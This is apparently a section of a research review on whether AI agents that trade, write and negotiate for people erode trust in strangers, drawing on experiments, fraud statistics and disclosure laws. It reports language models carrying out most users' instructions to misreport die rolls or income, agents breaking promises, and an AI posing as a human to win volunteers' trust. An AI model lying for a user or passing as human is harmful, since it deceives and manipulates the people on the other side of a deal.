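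How the agent behaves may matter more. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), 1,152 Chinese students played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner in each round. Before choosing, the partners exchanged messages and could promise to cooperate. Some students played with one another, and others with agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers told each agent to be selfish, cooperative or fair. A fair agent gave slightly more weight to its own result than to the joint result.

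Students who knew they were dealing with a machine cooperated with fair agents about as often as students cooperated with each other. They cooperated clearly less with selfish agents. They also cooperated less with cooperative agents, even though these agents kept every promise. Students rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy, likable and fair than human partners, but many cheated them anyway. Cheating a partner that always cooperates is both safe and profitable.

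Fair agents sometimes broke their promises, usually because they feared being cheated or ending up with less than their partner. Wang and colleagues suggest that this made them seem more like people, who cooperate as long as others do. Students paired with fair agents also expected more cooperation from other students than any other group did, and this expectation was closely linked to their own cooperation. But the fair agents differed from the others in many ways besides breaking promises, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. An agent that sometimes breaks promises would also put the reputation of the person it represents at risk.

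The finding that fair agents escape the penalty is less certain than it sounds. With 144 students in each group, the study could have detected a large gap but not a small one. The penalty was only about 0.14 standard deviations in the prisoner's dilemma that Dvorak and colleagues ran, and this study could easily have missed a gap of that size. Students also broke their promises to fair agents more often than to one another, and the agents had no person behind them whose money was at stake.

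### Honesty when a machine does the lying

People may also become less honest when they use agents. A seller who would never write that a cracked bicycle has no cracks might tell his agent to get the best price it can, and not ask how it does so.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this with a dice game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Each person saw ten die rolls and reported them, earning one cent per point reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total, and reporting a six every time earned 60. Some people reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report for them, and the researchers varied how people instructed it.

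| How people reported | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95 percent |
| Wrote a rule for each roll, such as "if it is a 3, report a 6" | About 75 percent |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from | About 50 percent |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15 percent |

Someone who writes "if it is a 3, report a 6" has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial toward profit can tell himself that he only expressed a preference and the program did the rest. This probably explains most, but not all, of the differences in the table. Even people who had to write the rules cheated more than those who reported for themselves, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected.

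The last figure slightly overstates the cheating, because the researchers counted people as honest only if they chose the most accurate of the dial's seven settings. Moving the dial one notch from there counted as partial cheating. The main pattern still held when they instead measured how much people's reports exceeded the real rolls. It also held in a second experiment, in which people could choose whether to use the program and about half did.

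People mostly instruct today's agents in ordinary language, so Köbis and colleagues also tested instructions of this kind. They had 390 people write instructions for a human agent and for a machine agent. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as among people who wrote rules. People did not clearly ask machines to cheat more often than they asked humans.

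Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of instructions to cheat fully, even though they lost money by refusing. The language models carried out about 95 percent of them in the dice game. About 14 in every 100 people wrote such an instruction, so human agents would have cheated fully for about 4 to 6 of those 14, and the models for about 13. Much of the honesty in dealings through human agents comes from agents who refuse to lie for a client.

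In a similar experiment, people reported their earnings and paid a 35 percent tax on the amount they declared, which went to the Red Cross. The models complied less often than in the earlier experiment, but still carried out about 60 percent of instructions to declare nothing. This time people did ask machines to cheat slightly more, with those instructing a machine wanting it to declare 82.9 percent of their income on average, compared with 85.0 percent for those instructing a human.

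Warnings helped most when the researchers ended the user's own instructions with a statement that the model was not permitted to misreport rolls under any circumstances. General reminders about fairness were much less effective for three of the four models. The developers have since replaced all four, so the compliance rates are probably out of date. The effect of the dial should last longer, because it depends on how people avoid feeling dishonest rather than on the model.

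In another experiment, Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. People tended to choose dishonest agents, and chose fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest humans. A seller who chooses an agent by how much money it makes could therefore end up with a dishonest one without asking it to lie.

A seller might also be less honest with a buyer who sends an agent. In an experiment by Alain Cohn, who led the wallet study, and his colleagues, people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a human (cited in Fernández Domingos et al., 2022, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*).

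In their own experiment, by contrast, groups cooperated more when artificial agents played for them. Each group had to put enough money into a shared fund to avoid a collective loss. Someone who instructs an agent in advance can't change her mind halfway through when another player annoys her. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of this research, likewise concludes that AI neither consistently weakens nor strengthens cooperation.

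The type of task may explain much of the difference. In the shared fund, everyone gained if the group succeeded, so delegating helped people stick to a plan they had reason to want. In the dice game, people gained by lying and nobody they knew lost anything. Selling a cracked bicycle is closer to the dice game, except that the buyer is a particular person who will be upset. That might make sellers more honest than the dice players, or using an agent might make the buyer easier to forget. Neither experiment involved a buyer, so it's unclear which would happen.

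### Giving people credit for a machine's kindness

People learn about strangers from how their deals with them go. If they do not know that some of the strangers are machines, they can draw the wrong conclusions.

In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* (2025), Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues had 675 people play a version of the trust game. In each round, a player called the selector had 10 points and met two candidates. She could ask each candidate a question, read the answers, and then either keep her points or give them to one candidate, who received 30 points and decided how many to return. In some groups, half of the candidates were bots using OpenAI's GPT-4o, and nobody told the selectors. Selectors met a new pair of candidates each round, so they could learn what candidates were like in general but not build a relationship with any one of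 them.

The bots returned about 19 points on average, while the human candidates in the same groups returned about 11. The bots also wrote messages more than twice as long, so an attentive selector could have told the bots from the humans. Yet selectors chose humans and bots about equally often, and they made more poor choices than selectors in groups without bots.

Selectors had not noticed that there were two kinds of candidate. In the first round, they expected a human candidate to return 11.8 points, close to the 12.9 that humans actually returned. By the last round they expected 13.7, while humans returned only 9.7. They were attributing the bots' generosity to the humans. By then, a selector who gave her points to a human expected to gain 3.7 but lost 0.3 on average. In groups without bots, selectors' expectations were about right.

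Hidden bots had raised people's opinion of strangers, but the strangers had not become more honest. On a survey, this might look like rebuilt trust. It would probably not last if the bots were removed, because selectors would start losing money on the people they had overrated, though Jiang and colleagues did not test this. If hidden agents were less honest than people, the same confusion would presumably make people think too badly of strangers.

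In a second experiment, the researchers told everyone that some candidates might be bots, and in half the groups they also labeled each candidate as a human or a bot. The labels at first made selectors less likely to choose bots. In the first two rounds, selectors who gave their points away chose the human 59 percent of the time. But after seeing what each candidate returned, they chose the human only 42 percent of the time in the last five rounds. Labels also reduced what selectors lost through poor choices, from 3.9 points a round to 2.7.

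The labels mostly helped selectors judge the bots. By the last round, selectors who saw labels expected 18.2 points from a bot, close to the actual figure. But they overrated humans about as much as selectors without labels did. It seems that meeting many generous bots can make people too optimistic about humans even when they know which partners are bots, though the experiment does not show why.

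Dvorak and colleagues found that people cooperated just as much when they did not know whether they were dealing with a machine. But their players made one decision per situation and never saw the result. Jiang and colleagues show that secrecy can cause problems when people have to learn over many rounds whom to rely on. Their results also suggest that the penalty for disclosure shrinks as people gain experience. That is more likely where people choose whom to rely on, as buyers do, than where they can profit by exploiting an agent, as the students in Wang's study did.

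Nobody had hired the bots, so their generosity cost no client anything. A seller would soon replace an agent that gave back two thirds of what buyers sent. Commercial agents will probably be less generous than these bots, so people dealing with them may see less generosity that they could mistake for a stranger's kindness.

### Whether the effects carry over to other people

All of these experiments measured what people did while machines were involved. For trust in strangers, the important question is how people behave afterwards with another person when no AI is present.

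In *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, Guingrich and Graziano (2024) write that shouting at a chatbot could release a person's anger and leave them calmer with people, or it could get them used to shouting, so that they do it more. Guingrich and Graziano think the evidence so far favors the second possibility.

The best evidence on cooperation comes from two experiments with 4,171 Americans, reported in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025). People played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a partner they believed to be either a bot or another participant. In fact, the partner was always a simple program that always cooperated, always cheated, chose at random, or copied the player's previous move. People then played ten more rounds with a real participant.

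People who had played with a supposed bot cooperated less with the new human partner. Their odds of cooperating were 0.48 times as high in the first experiment and 0.74 times as high in the second. If 60 percent would otherwise have cooperated in a given round, about 42 percent would have done so in the first experiment and 53 percent in the second.

The second experiment gives a more reliable figure for the drop in cooperation. In the first, people who had played a bot were more likely to suspect that their human partner was a bot too, which could explain part of the drop. In the second, the researchers changed how they paired people, and the difference in suspicion disappeared. People also reported less empathy toward a bot before playing, and this explained part of the later drop in cooperation.

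People also cooperated more with the next person if their first partner had copied their moves than if that partner had played at random. This effect did not clearly depend on whether they thought the first partner was a bot or a human. In the second experiment, it faded within about five rounds. People whose first partner always cheated became less cooperative as the second game went on. Estimates from the second experiment suggest that someone who had played a bot that returned cooperation would start out more cooperative than someone who had played a human who chose at random, but less cooperative than someone whose human partner had returned cooperation.

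Harrell and Traeger had no group that skipped the first game, so their experiments can't show whether playing with bots makes people less cooperative or playing with humans makes them more so. The effect on a buyer who replaces human sellers with agents could be the same either way. The bots were also very simple, could not talk and represented nobody. A player may cheat in a prisoner's dilemma because she expects her partner to cheat or because she cares less about him, so the game alone does not measure trust.

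In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (2024), people who spent less than three minutes working with what they thought was an AI were more demanding than people who thought they were working with a human, and they later judged another supposed participant more harshly. Both groups had worked with the same AI model, so the difference came from what they believed.

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, put 236 people into groups of three humans and one program, which they labeled as either a human or an AI. For ten rounds, members could pay into a shared pot that benefited everyone. The label changed average contributions by less than 5 percent of the amount people had available to give. In a one-time prisoner's dilemma afterwards, people from both kinds of group cooperated about equally often.

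Mutzner and colleagues think this is because members saw only the group's total contribution, so they could not tell what the AI had done. If so, people may react less to an AI when its actions are hidden within a group than when they deal with it one to one. But with fewer than 125 people per label, the study could easily have missed a gap of 10 percentage points in the final game. Players in that game were also dealing with someone from their own group, not a new stranger.

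There appears to be no published experiment in which AI agents deal on people's behalf and researchers then measure how much those people trust a new person. The closest studies use a simple program or a short chat instead of an agent, measure cooperation or opinions rather than trust, and follow people for only minutes.

A study could fill this gap by giving participants money and goods to trade with one another and randomly assigning them to one of four groups for several weeks: one trading in person, one trading through agents that say they are agents, one trading through agents that write as if they were the person they represent, and one not trading. Some goods would have faults that only the seller knew about. The researchers could count how often sellers hid these faults, and so separate a loss of trust caused by more cheating from one caused by the agents themselves.

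Afterwards, everyone would play a trust game with new strangers, without the agents, and answer the survey questions about in-groups and out-groups, then do both again a month later. The follow-up is needed because Harrell and Traeger followed people for only ten rounds with the new partner, which is too short to show how long any effect lasts.

Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 74 percent of people would normally trust a stranger, as in the game that Dvorak and colleagues used. Researchers would need about 230 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 62 percent. But the effect will probably be smaller once the agents are gone. Detecting a fall to 70 percent would take about 2,000 people in each of four groups, or 8,000 in all, nearly twice as many as Harrell and Traeger recruited.

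## Cheap deception and the retreat to people one knows

AI can also make people warier of strangers even when it plays no part in the deal. A buyer who has never met a seller judges him by signals, things she can observe and connect with honesty or ability, such as a reference or a careful letter. A signal helps her only if honest people send it more often than cheats do. A man selling one good bicycle can spend twenty minutes answering a buyer's questions, but a cheat writing to two hundred buyers used to have no time for that. Now a language model can write all two hundred answers, so the buyer learns little from a careful reply.

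### How a letter stops working

Suppose a buyer gains 20 from a trade if the stranger is honest and loses 60 if he is not. If the chance that he is honest is p, her average gain is 20p − 60(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.75. If 60 percent of strangers are honest and she picks one at random, she loses 12 on average. She could instead trade with a former colleague, who is reliable but has less of what she wants, so that trade is worth only 3 to her.

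At first, every honest stranger writes a careful letter, but only one cheat in five does. Out of 100 strangers, 60 honest people and 8 cheats write, so the chance that a letter writer is honest is 60 in 68, or 88 percent. A trade with a letter writer is worth 10.6, so she would rather trade with one than with her colleague.

Then AI makes letters almost free, and all 40 cheats write one. The chance that a letter writer is honest falls to 60 percent, and she goes back to her colleague. She would have gone back once 17 cheats wrote letters, because a letter writer would then have been worth less than 3 to her. The honest strangers lose a customer, although people are just as honest as before.

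If someone now offers a check that every honest stranger passes and only 10 percent of cheats do, 60 of the 64 people who pass are honest, or 94 percent. A trade with one of them is worth 15, more than she got when the letters still worked. She would pay up to 7.7 to check a stranger, trading with her colleague if the stranger fails.

The check reopens the trade, but it gives her no reason to think better of strangers. She can believe throughout that 40 in 100 would cheat her. Her opinion is more likely to fall because cheats can now write many more letters than honest people do. If each of the 40 cheats sends five letters and each of the 60 honest strangers sends one, she receives 200 letters from cheats and 60 from honest strangers. From her inbox, she might conclude that about three strangers in four are crooks, although only two in five are.

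The extra letters also weaken the check. If a tenth of the cheats' letters pass, 20 of them arrive alongside the 60 honest ones, so the chance that a letter is honest is exactly 75 percent and the trade is worth nothing. If she then deals only with people she knows, she is unlikely to find out that she has been too pessimistic, much like the people in Ermisch and Gambetta's experiment who rarely dealt with outsiders. Credentials that limit each person to one account would help by bringing the cheats back to one letter each.

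### Job applications

Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for small digital jobs, shows what happens when an informative signal becomes easy to produce. More than 99.9 percent of applications come from workers the employer has never hired. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for them. Each applicant wrote a short proposal and named a price between $30 and $250. They had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 18, mostly for how well the worker had tailored it to the job.

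Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, workers spent an average of less than a minute and a half reading the job post and writing the proposal, but proposals were still informative. The same worker usually wrote a more tailored proposal when they spent longer on it. Hired workers whose proposals scored one standard deviation (about 3 points) higher on tailoring were about 5 percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers evidently noticed, since a score that much higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26.

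In April 2023, the site introduced a tool that writes a proposal with one click. By 2024, proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Tailoring no longer predicted good work, and a one-standard-deviation improvement in it was now worth only $15 to a worker. Workers who spent longer on their applications still did better work, but employers could no longer tell this from their proposals. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower.

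Employers instead put more weight on what other employers had thought of a worker, though they were still hiring strangers. Before ChatGPT, a worker whose reputation score on the site was one standard deviation higher could charge about $28 more and have the same chance of getting the job. By 2024, the difference was $46.

A worker's record is a poor replacement for a good proposal. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other things employers could see about a worker explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability. Relying on records also hurts newcomers, who lack the one signal that had gained value. Their share of applications rose from 13 to 21 percent.

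Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT, then simulated it without proposals to find out who loses when proposals become useless. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Abler workers tended to need slightly higher pay to take a job, so they did worse once price mattered more. Wages fell by 5 percent. Employers were about as well off as before, because they hired less able workers but paid them less.

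These figures come from a simulation, not from data on whom employers hired after ChatGPT. The simulation leaves out other effects of AI, such as making weak programmers more productive. The signal concerned ability rather than honesty, although an employer who can't judge either faces a similar risk.

The real market stayed open, unlike the one in the example. Employers posted about 1,440 of these jobs a month before ChatGPT's release and about 1,380 a month afterwards. The share of posts that led to a hire fell by only 3 percent, and the share of jobs completed fell by 1 percent.

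One likely reason is that Freelancer.com limits what an employer can lose by handling the payment, letting employers pay in stages and settling disputes for a fee. If the buyer in the example could lose only 20 instead of 60, she would need only half of strangers to be honest. A stranger picked at random would then be worth 4 to her, slightly more than her colleague. So where a platform caps the loss, easily written letters may do more harm to the good workers they make harder to spot than to trade as a whole.

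### Patience as a signal

People also judge strangers by how much time those strangers give them. Someone who writes every day for weeks and remembers your sister's name seems to care, because few cheats would spend so long on one person.

Criminal gangs had found a way around this before language models existed. In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer befriends the victim over weeks or months and then steers him toward a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around the Southeast Asian compounds that run these scams. Most had been trafficked and forced to work there. In one operation of about 300 people, 87 percent of the staff found and befriended victims. The gangs could spend so long on each victim because they paid very little for the labor.

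AI could make scams even cheaper to run. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward mentioned using ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a fully automated scam, and they said the main obstacle was cost, since trafficked labor was cheaper than an AI model. The price of using AI models has been falling, so this may soon change.

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could win a stranger's trust. For a week, 22 volunteers texted with two partners, one human and one AI, believing both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded about ten volunteers (46 percent), and the human partners persuaded four (18 percent). The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI, especially emotional trust, and sent it between 70 and 80 percent of their messages.

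The human partners were university staff with six hours of training who did this as part of their regular jobs, though press reports have made it sound like a contest with criminals. *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) calls the human partner a "human scammer". Real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their quotas. The human partner also recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity app, and some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app.

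The experiment had only 22 volunteers, who knew they were in a study, so we can't tell from it how much better the AI was. But it shows that an AI can hold a stranger's attention and trust for a week at least as well as an ordinary person who is trying to. The models it used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are now well behind the best.

Some of the AI's success probably depended on people not knowing it was an AI. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 2,400 people in six countries talk to what they knew was a chatbot. A warmer, more informal style made it seem more humanlike but didn't reliably increase trust, and the effect on trust differed by country.

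The volunteers in the scam experiment rated their trust while they still believed both partners were people. The ratings therefore can't show whether someone who learns that a friendly stranger was a machine is colder to the next friendly stranger, which is the question that matters most here.

### Fraud and cloned voices

Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026). Many of the impostors posed as a bank, another business or a government agency. The figures don't show that AI is the main cause of the increase.

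The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) puts reported losses to all kinds of fraud at about $3 billion in 2020, nearly $9 billion in 2022 and $15.9 billion in 2025. Reported losses had therefore roughly tripled by the time ChatGPT came out. Most fraud goes unreported. In one study the FTC cites, only 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. The agency estimates that total losses in 2024 could have been as high as $195.9 billion.

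The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints that mention AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4 percent of the $20.9 billion in losses that people reported to the FBI that year. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses. The count began in 2025, so it can't be compared with earlier years. The FBI thinks many victims don't realize that a scammer used AI, which would make the figures too low, though some victims may blame AI for an ordinary fraud.

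Some scammers use AI to imitate relatives instead of strangers. In what the FBI calls a distress scam, the scammer calls in the cloned voice of a grandchild or other loved one and claims to be in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these scams in 2025, less than 1 percent of all reported losses to AI fraud.

That is a small sum, but scammers can clone the voices of the people someone would retreat to. A grandmother's trust in her grandson doesn't help her if she can't tell whether he is the one calling. She may trust him as much as ever but trust the telephone less.

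Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* recommends agreeing on a secret word for such calls, as does the National Cybersecurity Alliance. The Alliance suggests sharing the word in person or over an encrypted channel, and says workplaces could use one too. The word works like the check in the earlier example. Suppose a grandmother thinks a call is equally likely to be real or fake, her real grandson remembers the word nine times in ten, and an impostor guesses it one time in a hundred. If the caller knows the word, the chance that he is her grandson rises to 99 percent. If he doesn't, it falls to 9 percent, and she can hang up and call her grandson's own number.

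### Signs of a retreat

Advice like this is evidence of experts' fears, but it doesn't establish what families do. Stories about a family that uses a password, or an employer who says she now hires only through friends, are anecdotes. To find out whether people are retreating, researchers would need data such as the share of jobs filled by referral before and after ChatGPT, or the share of secondhand sales that moved from open websites to invitation-only groups.

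There are good reasons to expect some retreat to people one knows. An employee who recommends a friend looks bad if the friend does poor work, so a recommendation is harder to fake than an application letter. A closed group can also expel a cheat. But gossip and exclusion don't work on outsiders, and a capable person who knows nobody in the group gets no offer.

The Freelancer.com data are the best evidence here, and they suggest that employers stayed on the site but changed which strangers they chose. Because people use the site to hire strangers, the data can't show what was happening at companies that could easily fill a job through their staff.

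A rise in referrals wouldn't prove that employers had become less trusting. The average job on Freelancer.com drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, and an employer with 63 proposals to read may turn to a friend's suggestion just to save time. Milgram argued that city dwellers ignore passers-by for a similar reason, because there are too many of them. If employers are using referrals to save time, a better way of sorting applications could lead them to hire strangers again, even if their opinion of the applicants hasn't changed.

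Official advice sometimes tells people to avoid dealing with strangers and sometimes gives them a way to check strangers. The FTC advises people in online romances not to send money to anyone they have never met in person, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Sounds Alarm as Imposter Scams Steal $3.5 Billion*. That is sensible for romances, but a shopper who always followed it could hardly buy from a stranger online. In June 2026, the FTC and its partners ran a campaign called Never Ever, which teaches people what governments and businesses will never ask for. For example, the FTC will never tell anyone to transfer money. A person who knows this rule can keep taking calls from strangers and hang up only on those who break it.

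### Turning to AI because people seem untrustworthy

Some people may respond to distrust by relying on an AI instead of family and friends. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) call this "deferred trust" in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*. They gave 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia 30 situations, such as wanting to know when the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge on somebody. For each one, the students chose an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest as their guide.

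Students who had said they trusted priests, peers and adults less were more likely to choose the AI. But students overall chose adults most often, 35 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the AI. They mostly turned to the AI for facts and to people for social and moral questions. On average, they also rated their trust in adults and peers higher than their trust in AI.

The study is too small to support strong conclusions, and it can't show that distrust caused the students' choices. A student who asks a chatbot about the light bulb may just want a quick answer. None of the guides was a stranger in the sense that matters for trade, and the students had nothing to lose by choosing badly. At most, the results suggest that people sometimes ask an AI for advice instead of someone they know.

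If distrust leads people to use AI agents, a survey could find that users are less trusting than other people even if the agents had no effect on anyone's trust.

Whether relying on an AI would replace trust in strangers or make up for the lack of it depends on what people use it for. Suppose the buyer in the earlier example instead thinks that only 40 percent of strangers are honest. On her own, she would never trade with one. If an AI agent runs the check that passes every honest stranger and a tenth of the cheats, she will think that 87 percent of those who pass are honest, which is enough for her to trade. The agent lets her deal with strangers despite her distrust, and she trusts it, or the company behind it, to have checked them.

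She could also learn from the agent that strangers are more honest than she thought. If only 40 percent were honest, as she believed, 46 in 100 would pass the check. In fact 60 percent are honest, so 64 pass. If the agent reports how many people it checked and how many it turned away, she has evidence of her mistake. If it shows her only the sellers who passed, she may credit the agent for every honest sale and go on thinking that most people would cheat her.

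## Design choices and the direction each pushes

An agent's developer can decide alone what the agent tells its user about the strangers it turned away, while other design choices belong to lawmakers, platforms or the people trading. No published experiment has measured how any of these choices changes trust in new strangers once the agents are gone. The evidence comes from experiments on cooperation with machines, experiments on trust without AI, and simulations, and for several choices there is only an argument.

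### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer AI systems in the European Union to design them so that people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

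The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) apply the disclosure rule to agents that negotiate or buy, which must disclose that they are AI and whom they act for. A notice in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is calling the agent an "assistant". William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

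Much of the trade described in earlier sections falls outside the rule. If a buyer's agent deals only with a seller's agent, neither has to identify itself to the other, though the European Commission expects an agent to tell its own user when it relies on another AI's output. A seller who has a chatbot draft his answers, then reads and sends them himself, does not have to disclose the chatbot's role either.

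US rules on disclosing bots vary by state. New Jersey requires anyone who uses a bot to sell or advertise merchandise or real estate to disclose it at the start, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). California's general bot law covers only people who hide the bot to mislead the other side. In September 2026 the governor also approved the California Legislature's *AB 1609* (2026), which bars large businesses from presenting a customer service chatbot as human.

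Maine requires disclosure when a reasonable consumer could mistake the chatbot for a person. Utah usually requires a business to disclose only if the customer clearly asks, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*. In riskier dealings, such as those involving financial or health services, the business must disclose without being asked. Some of these laws may not last, because a December 2025 executive order directed the US Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy (Baker Botts, 2026).

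Disclosing that an agent is an AI seems to make people less cooperative, at least at first. Fewer players in Dvorak and colleagues' trust game sent money when they knew ChatGPT would decide for the other person. Harrell and Traeger's players cooperated less with the next human if they believed their last partner was a bot. Naming the person behind the agent may not help much, because Dvorak's players already knew a real person would get the money.

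The case for disclosure is that it lets people learn whom to blame. Suppose half the sellers a buyer deals with are people, who mislead her one time in ten, and half are agents that write like people and mislead her three times in ten. Without labels, she will conclude that people mislead her two times in ten. With labels, she could learn the right figure. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, however, labels improved people's estimates of the bots but not of humans. The drawback of disclosure is therefore better established than its benefit to trust in strangers. Another reason to require disclosure is that a buyer may simply want to know.

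### Whom the agent serves

An AI agent can rank offers by what is best for its user or partly by what sellers pay its developer. Under US agency law, a human broker has to put the client's interests first and may not take secret payments from the other side. The law does not treat a program as an agent in this sense, so its developer owes the user these duties only if a contract, a court or a legislature imposes them.

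In an earlier example, a developer earned a $14 commission by steering a buyer to a bicycle that cost her $30 more. If this happens in one purchase out of ten, the developer earns $1.40 per purchase on average and the buyer loses $3. She would be better off paying a $1.40 fee per purchase for an agent that takes no commissions. But she would see the fee and doesn't see the $3 loss, so the commission-free agent may lose customers to the one that charges no fee.

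Hidden steering probably has little effect on a user's opinion of strangers. If she discovers it, she may come to suspect every seller who appeared at the top of her list. *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce*, an opinion piece by Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues (2026), argues that outcomes that favor sellers and platforms at users' expense erode trust in agent services as a whole. That is plausible, but it concerns trust in agents rather than trust in strangers.

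An agent that pursued only its user's gain would also damage trust, because it would lie to the other side whenever lying helped its user. A broker who does that is personally liable for fraud, even if his client told him to do it, and the human agents in the experiments by Köbis and colleagues mostly refused to cheat. A program faces no such liability, so its developer has to build in the refusal. The closest thing to a test of this choice is the dice game, where an explicit ban on misreporting reduced cheating by language models more than general reminders about fairness did.

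An honest agent may get worse results for its user than one that lies, so sellers could gradually switch to agents that lie unless the ban on lying covers every agent in the market.

### Who pays for the agent's mistakes

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every U.S. state has adopted, allows two programs to form a binding contract even if no person looked at the terms. So the woman whose agent bought a steel bicycle she can't carry upstairs probably has to pay for it. The Act does let people undo their own mistakes, such as ordering 11 items instead of 1, if the other side's program gave them no chance to correct the mistake and they promptly report it and return the goods unused. It has no such rule for mistakes by a person's own agent, which it leaves to general contract law.

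Businesses can't easily blame their software either. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The director of Utah's Division of Consumer Protection told reporters that "the chatbot did it" would be no excuse for deceptive practices, according to KSL's *Utah lawmakers bolster AI consumer protection laws*.

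None of this settles whether the buyer can recover her loss from the company that built her agent. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt analyzes the problem using the law and economics of human agents. People who can't watch their agents directly usually rely on incentive pay, monitoring and the threat of punishment. Kolt doubts that these will work well on programs that act very fast, at large scale, and for reasons nobody can fully interpret. He argues for new technical and legal infrastructure that makes agents' actions visible and someone liable for them.

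Liability matters for trust in strangers because the buyer can learn from a good dispute process who was at fault. In the earlier example of the cracked frame, a buyer who knew that agents also spoil deals put the chance that the seller was a cheat at 72 percent. If an investigation finds that the seller caused the problem, the chance rises to 90 percent. If it finds that the seller did everything right and the agent spoiled the deal, the chance falls to 10 percent, because a cheat would rarely have done everything right.

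A platform that refunds everyone without asking questions gives the user none of this information, though it is cheaper to run and she will probably like it better. A rule that made the developer pay for the agent's errors would require someone to identify those errors first, and the agents' written records would help. It would also raise the price of agents and might make users careless about their instructions. One compromise would have the developer pay when the agent ignores an instruction and the user pay when she forgets to mention the stairs. No experiment has tested how any of these rules affects trust.

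### Proving who is behind an agent

A seller who receives an offer from an agent may want proof that a real buyer authorized it. The European Commission suggests that digital identity wallets, which the EU is introducing for its citizens, could hold electronic certificates of an agent's identity and permissions. These would give the seller someone to hold responsible, but wouldn't show whether the buyer is honest.

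Personhood credentials address the problem of one person pretending to be many. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose that a trusted issuer, such as a government, check that someone is a real person and give her no more than one credential. She can then prove to a website that she is a person without revealing who she is. Each website sees a different pseudonym, so websites can't combine what they know about her. She could also use the credential to show that an agent acts for a real person.

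In the previous section's example, 40 cheats wrote so many letters that fewer than one in four came from the 60 honest strangers. A credential that held everyone to one letter would give the buyer an accurate picture of strangers again. That alone would not bring back any trade, because only three in five strangers are honest, which is too few for her to risk dealing with one at random. She would also need a way to check each stranger.

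Credentials would also stop a banned cheat from coming back under a new name, which would make bad ratings useful again. But if privacy protection keeps websites from linking pseudonyms, a cheat banned from one site can start afresh on the next. Letting sites compare records would catch him, but it would also let them track everyone else.

Honest people without a personhood credential could end up worse off than they are now. Suppose that, among 100 strangers, 54 of the 60 honest ones and 10 of the 40 cheats have a credential. Only 6 of the 36 people without one, or 17 percent, are honest. A sensible buyer would avoid all 36, including a refugee with no papers or an old man who couldn't work the application. Cheats can also buy or borrow credentials, and an operation like the 300-person one that Gressel and colleagues describe has 300 real people who could each qualify for one. The case for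 personhood credentials rests on arguments like these, because no experiment has tested their effect on trust.

### Where a reputation counts

A platform can keep its users' ratings to itself or let people take them elsewhere. The trader in the earlier example has future dealings worth 95 to him. If a fifth of his trade is on one platform and his ratings stay there, getting caught costs him at most 19, so he will cheat whenever he can gain more than that. If his ratings follow him everywhere and everyone reads them, getting caught costs him 95.

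Portable ratings might also help buyers learn about the seller himself, whereas a badge that works on only one site may lead them to credit the site instead. In Kuwabara's test, ratings left people more trusting than contracts did, but nobody has run a comparable test of portable ratings.

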